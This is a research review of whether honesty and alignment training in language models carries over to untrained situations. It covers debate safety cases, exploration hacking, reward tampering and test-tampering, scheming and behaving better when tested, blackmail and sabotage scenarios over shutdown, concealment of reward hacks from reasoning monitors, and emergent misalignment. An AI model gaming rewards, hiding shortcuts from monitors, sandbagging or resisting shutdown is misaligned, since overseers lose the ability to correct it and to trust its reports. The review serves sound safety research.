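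The standard proof of such a bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, although Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them. More importantly, the argument assumes a good objective, so the training signal has to penalize the lie when it occurs. If nobody can recognize a kind of lie, retraining won't remove it, however common it is. Christiano accepts that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through many small changes that people don't understand.

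Retraining also always uses past cases. *Whack-a-mole* points out that a model might be able to tell these from current ones, for instance by the software versions a task mentions, and behave well only on the past ones.

### The debate safety case

The most detailed plan for tolerating some remaining errors comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

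Developers train the agent through debate. One copy of the model breaks an argument for its answer into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome. The aim is a game in which neither copy can gain by being dishonest. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
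2. When they play such strategies, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers, so innocent mistakes count against the limit too. Their plan doesn't require training to remove every kind of dishonesty. But nobody can tell where the judge's mistakes are, so they assume each remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask whether the agent could make enough errors to do serious damage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1 per cent, which allows about 10 bad actions per run on average. If successful sabotage takes at least 50, a run with the average number of errors is safe.

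A long tail of tasks could undermine this calculation. An average error rate of 0.1 per cent could mean 10 bad actions in every run. It could also mean that one run in 200 concerns a rare topic and contains 2,000 bad actions, a fifth of its total, while the other runs contain none. Buhl and colleagues warn that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, but errors can accumulate within a single run without coordination. The limit therefore has to hold for each run, not just on average.

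Some of the plan's safeguards would help with this. Debate evaluates every action, and the agent retrains at regular intervals during the run. A separate checker model then debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. These measures work against a cluster of errors that debate can detect, but not if the judge is reliably wrong about the rare topic.

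The sampling problem also applies to the claim that the debaters have found their best strategies. A model might avoid trying a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which is called *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way. One of their ideas is to train one debater further against a fixed opponent and see whether the opponent starts to lose. They don't yet know how to get such evidence reliably, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case.

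The plan fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, so that training can respond to bad proposals before they do harm. They also think that judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones, in which case the errors left after training would be mostly harmless. That seems reasonable for honest mistakes, but the opposite could be true for deliberate dishonesty, because a model has more reason to hide a serious act than a trivial one.

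## Tests of whether honesty training reaches situations it did not cover

Developers can test whether corrections carry over by training a model against misbehaviour in some situations, then comparing how often it misbehaves in other situations before and after the training. The memorization score relies on a similar comparison. If every kind of dishonesty needed its own examples, the rate of misbehaviour would fall in the trained situations and stay the same in the others.

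Suppose training cuts a model's lies from 20 to 2 per cent of its answers in the trained situations, and from 20 to 11 per cent in situations held out of training. The training has removed 90 per cent of the lies in the trained situations and 45 per cent in the held-out ones, so half of the correction carried over.

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model to behave well on some tasks carried over only partly to another. They first trained the model on a series of tasks in which misbehavior was rewarded, from flattering users about their politics to marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not had in training. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered tests to hide the change.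 After they retrained the model to behave well on the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. Because the tampering was already so rare, it is hard to say how much of the correction carried over.

### Large reductions on unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported a much larger effect in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a short set of written principles before acting. The central principle was to take no covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

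The test used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The training therefore removed about 97 per cent of covert actions in situations it had not covered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training must cover each case.

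Some of the remaining failures were serious, and the average doesn't show how they were distributed. A rate of 0.4 per cent could mean one failure in 250 attempts on every evaluation, or about 10 per cent on one evaluation and none on the other 25. In the second case, one kind of situation would still need its own correction. Schoen and colleagues also tried the training on a model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further probing still found misbehaviour.

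The models may also have recognized the tests, since they often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. When Schoen and colleagues manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

More frequent suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole fall in misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it misbehaves in 13 per cent of all runs, it must suspect a test in 35 per cent of them. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4 per cent with no other change, it would have to suspect a test in 98 per cent of runs.

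Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to check whether honesty training reaches situations it did not cover. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test, but its written output did not mention this.

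Not all honesty training carries over this well. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model for honesty and measured how often it lied in held-out situations across eight domains. The rate fell by 11 percentage points, to 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead lowered the rate by about 5 points, which could have been chance.

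A drop in held-out lies also doesn't prove that the training examples about honesty caused it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Chinese Qwen models that censor some topics. In some of its training examples, an assistant gave a dishonest answer and then admitted this when the user asked. Models trained on a control dataset, Alpaca, also scored high on honesty, though it consists of ordinary instructions and answers that aren't specifically about honesty.

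Training on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made little difference, so the original answers may have helped because the models picked up non-Chinese values from them. An honesty experiment needs a control group trained on ordinary data from the same source. Without one, researchers may attribute an effect to the honesty content when it came from the data's source.

### Training on cases like the test

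*Teaching Claude Why*, from Anthropic (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compares several kinds of training data on the same held-out tests. The goal was to stop *agentic misalignment*, a failure in tasks where a model acts on its own, for example by reading and sending emails. In one fictional scenario, the model reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model resorts to blackmail. Two other scenarios test whether it will sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The tests cover more than dishonesty, although framing someone is plainly dishonest.

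The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose original training finished before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the training data could not have included them. The model might still have inferred that it was being tested. The table shows how often it took the harmful option, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
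| Similar scenarios, with answers that avoid the harmful option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

The second row is surprising because the rate fell by only a third, even though Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down a temptation much like those in the tests. This result counts against an assumption behind the argument for case-by-case coverage, that a corrected example fixes its own kind of situation.

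To get better answers, they added instructions to the prompt, for example that the assistant was deeply opposed to deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still avoided the harmful option, but it was now more likely to explain its ethical reasons. That brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. (The explanations were part of the visible answer, since the models had no separate reasoning stage in these experiments.)

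The advice examples differed more from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant suggests ways to speed up decisions but leaves the choice of threshold to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests.

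The last row suggests why. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, the last of which was to rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, close to the 22 per cent with no additional training, so training on advice was not enough by itself. The quality of the answers mattered far more than whether the examples covered the right situations.

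Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced harmful choices in those tests but did not reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on advice scored as the least misaligned overall. Released models showed a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

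Correcting caught cases one by one lowers the score on the test that caught them, so the test becomes less useful for detecting whatever dishonesty remains.

The three scenarios were not completely independent of the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice from a description of the behaviour that worried them, the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many versions of their datasets using scores on the scenarios. Some of the improvement from 22 to 1 per cent may therefore come from choosing data that suited these tests. The wider audit is better evidence that the training carries over to other situations, because they did not build the training data around it.

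### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. They tested the model in the research-sabotage scenario under different names. It misbehaved less often when it was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though still often. The good behaviour seemed to depend partly on the model playing a character called Claude.

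They therefore tried to change the model's expectations about AI in general by training models on fictional stories about an AI that behaves in line with the constitution, and then on ordinary conversations. The comparison models were trained only on the same conversations, which avoids the problem with the Alpaca control. The stories were not about blackmail or any of the other tests, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced harmful choices.

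In a larger experiment, Kutasov and colleagues combined stories with documents that discussed the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories of good psychological health, in which characters set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations, cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. They don't know whether the psychological content was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

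A model might also memorize the constitution and recite it without acting on it. Among models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less often. This correlation is encouraging but not decisive, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. They had therefore learned a description of Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves.

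The benefits lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning on safety tasks. The versions that had been trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead.

The documents a model trains on first can also affect what it learns from later corrections. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. This is direct evidence that one set of corrections can fit more than one rule, and that other training can determine which rule a model learns.

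Anthropic's later assessment is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training carried over badly, and the advice dataset was the best of many attempts. Lindsey gives a general judgement rather than an experiment. Lindsey's team investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, which would make it especially aware of failures. But Lindsey's judgement covers more recent models, whereas most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The fall from 22 to 1 per cent on those models may not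 be typical of what developers can achieve now.

### From conversations to agents

Safety training in ordinary conversations does not always repair behaviour in agentic tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models.

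In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned *reward hacking* (earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task) and began to misbehave in other ways too. The researchers then applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, a problem that more varied safety training did fix.

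Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the blackmail. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough when people mostly used models for chat, but it was not enough once the models began to act as agents.

To test this, they added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions to existing safety conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were no help in answering them. Scores on the three agentic scenarios then improved slightly faster during training than with the original conversations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes this sort of change, which varies irrelevant details, from adding difficult borderline cases. If someone trains a network to recognize forks, photographs with different patterned surfaces vary irrelevant details, while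 a fork with six prongs is a borderline case.

But a lack of agentic examples can't be the whole problem, because the advice conversations contained no agentic tasks either and still nearly eliminated the harmful choices. The advice included reasons that apply equally well when a model acts for itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model was also harder to repair because it had been rewarded for cheating throughout its reinforcement learning, which may be another reason ordinary conversations did not fix it.

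### When training hides the behaviour

A correction can also fail in the very situations it covers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| | Change during training |
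|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model wrote much less about shortcuts, but its solutions did not show fewer of them. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The number of hacking-related words must therefore have fallen much faster than the number of hacks mentioned, perhaps because the model discussed them more briefly.

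In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway by rewarding solutions that pass.

An invented example shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 40 per cent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 per cent. A pass earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.6 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

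| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 |

The penalty makes honesty earn more reward than an open shortcut, as intended. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns more than either, so training reinforces it as soon as the model tries it. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would apply only to shortcuts the model mentions. The developers would have to detect shortcuts by checking the solutions, or write tests that a shortcut can't pass.

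Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A monitor can at least catch a shortcut that the model takes openly. Such monitoring may become less reliable even without a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

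The same thing could happen to any correction that depends on what a rater can see. If raters penalize a model for inventing citations but never look the citations up, they will penalize only the implausible ones. The model could then learn to invent more convincing citations, and raters would flag fewer of them even if the model invented just as many.

### Uncovered situations and narrow rules

Misbehaviour may survive training because the training never covered the situation, so the model behaves there much as it did before. It may also survive because the model learned a rule that excludes the situation, such as "be honest when someone might check". In both cases the model scores well in training and badly elsewhere. More varied examples should help if the situation wasn't covered, but they won't remove a narrow rule if every new example is also one that someone might check.

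Experimenters can distinguish the two by keeping the task the same and changing only the feature that the suspected rule depends on:

| Experiment | If the situation was uncovered | If the model learned "be honest when someone might check" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove signs of checking from a task like those in training | Little change | More dishonesty |
| Add signs of checking to an unfamiliar task | Little change | Less dishonesty |
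| Train on more varied tasks, all with obvious checks | Less dishonesty on unfamiliar tasks | Little change where checks are unlikely |

The Gemini run is the clearest evidence that training can teach a narrow rule. Google measured the hacks during the training in which the penalty applied, so a lack of coverage can't explain why they continued. The model learned something closer to "don't mention shortcuts" than to "don't take them". Rewarding silent shortcuts is enough to produce this rule, so the model need not have deliberately planned to deceive the grader.

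The evidence for uncovered situations is less direct. More varied safety training corrected the agentic behaviour of MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, and adding unused tool descriptions to training slightly improved Claude's. If either model had learned a firm rule to behave well only under supervision, these changes should have made little difference, unless they also affected when the model thought it was supervised. However, both results also fit a rule like "behave well in ordinary conversations", which the new examples would have contradicted. Developers can easily correct such a narrow rule once they identify it, because they can produce as many counterexamples as they like.

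Counterexamples are harder to produce for a rule that depends on whether answers are checked, because a developer has to check an answer to correct it. But the model's behavior would depend on whether it expects a check, so a developer could give it tasks that appear unmonitored and secretly grade the answers. This works only while the model can't tell such tasks from real ones, so unspoken test awareness of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found is a problem for training as well as for testing.

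Changing Claude's name in the sabotage scenario also kept the task the same. The model sabotaged more often under other names, which Kutasov and colleagues interpret as a sign that it falls back on its original training. It could equally have learned a narrow rule, "Claude behaves well". The experiment shows that the name matters, but not whether the model learned to treat other names differently or never learned what to do under them. Comparing sabotage rates for the same names before and after safety training would help. If the rate fell under Claude's name but stayed the same under other names, the training did not affect behavior under the other names. If the rate under other names rose, the training taught the model to treat them differently.

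The results on test awareness need the same comparison. Schoen and colleagues showed that o3 behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, but a model might do that before any anti-scheming training. Two invented outcomes show why the starting point matters:

| Covert actions | Before training | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a test | 8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Model suspects nothing | 16% | 0.6% | 15% |

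In both outcomes the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In outcome A, the training has worked almost equally well whether or not the model suspects one, so most of the correction carried over. In outcome B, the model has learned to behave well only when it suspects a test. An overall fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent rules out outcome B only if there were a fair number of runs in which the model did not suspect a test.

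Training may also cover the situation but reward the wrong behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour in current models to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. A model that only appears to have succeeded at such a task may still earn the reward. According to the post, training a model's character does not overcome this in practice.

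Kutasov and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the blackmail but rejected it as the main cause, partly because misbehaviour fell further during reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it gives little evidence about whether training on coding and other skills had caused the problem. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack if its training rewarded hacking.

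Better grading would test this explanation directly. If developers corrected the rewards on existing tasks and the misbehaviour also disappeared from new ones, it could be explained without a lack of coverage or a rule about checking. The Redwood post expresses uncertainty about how much misbehaviour would remain, because some tasks may reward the appearance of success in ways that are hard to remove, and a model could carry the habit into its everyday work.

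## When a few training examples change behaviour widely

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere, which would not happen if it learned each kind of behaviour separately. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. They named this *emergent misalignment*.

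Betley and colleagues' main test was eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. *Conditional misalignment*, by several of the same researchers, reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, or 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The 20 per cent figure overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

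Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not produce broad misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it mattered whether the code suggested an assistant that would harm its user.

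This is strong evidence against the premise that training in one kind of situation doesn't change behaviour in others. The exchanges included nothing about Nazis and no medical advice, yet training on them changed the model's answers about both.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, in two runs with different random seeds. Another model then scored each version's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored.

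| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

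GPT-4o's gap was 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both runs. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on the same test, though that test is closer to medical harm than to code.

They also found that the broad change usually came late. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment with little loss of the skill. A model can therefore learn a narrow behaviour without the broad one, at least for a while.

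Larger models were more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between size and susceptibility among eight open models, and the worst affected had 14 billion parameters. The two results may not conflict, because none of those eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mainly from models with more than 200 billion.

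### Persona features and the way back

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they first showed that bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as insecure code. They then searched for what these models had in common:

1. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. It produced 2.1 million features.
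2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Weakening these features in the misaligned models reduced it.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A model playing an ill-meaning character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character, including its other habits.

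Reversing the effect took very little data. The researchers trained the insecure-code model for 35 steps on batches of four secure-code answers, which makes 140 examples (the paper says 120), and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent.

That score comes from the 44 standard prompts, and the restoration looks less complete on a broader set. Every type of misbehaviour became less common there, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The broader set covered more types of misbehaviour, but it was not a search for rare or unusual prompts. The broad misbehaviour also went away more easily than the specific habit that had caused it, since the model corrected with health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code than the one corrected with secure code.

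In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also tested how far such corrections reach. They divided their data by topic (medicine, finance or sport) and by task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks, but good examples from almost any combination of topic and task brought average misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 topics.

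The speed of recovery may be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned Qwen model recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist further harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data, but it is a reason to check whether good and bad examples differ in some trivial way.

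### A bad character, or resemblance to the training data

Studies of other models support the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports identifying the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful training.

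In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that resemblance to the training data explains more. They measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each test prompt and its average representation of the harmful training prompts. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before training.

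Distance should matter little if training had simply switched on an evil character. When Li and colleagues instructed models to be evil instead of training them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, although it varied widely from model to model. They also rewrote training data in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code with the same content, which cut misalignment by about half.

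These explanations can both be partly right. A model may have a ready-made representation of bad characters, and prompts that resemble the training data may trigger it more strongly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that the original model's internal activity partly predicts which questions it will affect.

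The dispute matters for rare dishonesty because a correction that changed the model's character would reach cases nobody thought of. If the correction's effect instead faded as situations became less like the training examples, it would be weakest in those least like anything the testers had seen. Li and colleagues measured how harmful training spreads, not how corrections do, so it is still unknown which of these would happen.

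### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

*Conditional misalignment* describes several cases where a model passes the standard test but fails when a prompt contains a cue from the harmful data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string or a remark that the task is for a class. The corrected GPT-4o model that still misbehaved on coding-like prompts is one of these cases.

| Model and training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the cue |
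|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

The third row weakens the evidence from one of the original controls. An innocent purpose prevented the misalignment that the standard questions could detect, but some misalignment remained in GPT-4.1 and almost none in GPT-4o. The last row is more encouraging than the others because correcting the model removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even with the cue.

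A tester who knows the harmful data can guess such cues, but others are hard to foresee. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was meant to explain the answers away. When prompted without it, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

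Measuring internal features might catch some of what prompts miss. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were harmful, while the misalignment score was still zero. This works for a feature researchers already know to look for, but it is much less clear that it would reveal an unfamiliar kind of dishonesty.

### Examples, rewards and reasons

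A popular view is that a model memorizes cases under *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to reproduce example answers, but learns a rule under reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, directions changed from compass points in training to left and right in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

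| Accuracy under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Much of this stark contrast seems to come from the examples. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They then built a fake test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring followed the old one. Models generally did about as well on it as on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were not following the instructions.

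The instructions never changed in training, so the models could do well without using them. When Lin and colleagues gave the four Sokoban moves new random names in every example, supervised models followed unfamiliar instructions well. Adding worked reasoning also helped them with harder puzzles. With both changes, they matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning. Honesty examples could have the same weakness. If someone asks for a source in every example, the model never has to learn what to do when nobody asks.

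Reinforcement learning also tends to use more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning eight attempts at each problem and supervised training one correct solution. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one solution per problem did less well. Supervised training did about as well when it used about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning used, and did better with a suitable mix of sources.

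Hou and colleagues attribute this to a long tail of solution methods. They identified 138 methods in the training solutions, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare ones, and the trained models used these methods on problems outside mathematics. So the training data still needed to cover the methods, but one method can solve problems on many subjects.

Other work leaves the general question unsettled. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports findings on both sides. Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour. OpenAI's o3-mini model became broadly misaligned when OpenAI rewarded it for bad answers in a single subject.

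Reasons seem to matter whichever method is used. The legitimate purpose in Betley and colleagues' control served as a reason, and *Teaching Claude Why* got far better results from answers that explained their ethics. *Conditional misalignment* tested this more directly by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers that another model had been told to write. When a prompt repeated that instruction, 6.3 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Including the other model's reasoning, which typically noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, cut this to 3.1 per cent. A reason narrows down which rule an example illustrates.

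### What a broad change leaves uncertain

Even if a few thousand bad examples can corrupt a model, a few thousand good ones may not make it honest, because good examples rule out less. Sabotaging a user's code for no reason is hard to reconcile with being a well-meaning assistant, while an honest answer is also consistent with being honest only when someone might check.

The recoveries also leave this question open, because the models had already learned to behave well before a short period of harmful training made them behave badly. A hundred good examples may be enough to undo that. Dishonesty that a model learned during its main training, perhaps because it earned reward, could be much harder to remove.

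Honesty also does not always change together with other behaviour. Only 5 of the 15 affected runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent, while its score on an honesty test fell only from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Strengthening an internal direction for honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent, but 24.2 per cent of the model's answers to the other questions were still misaligned.

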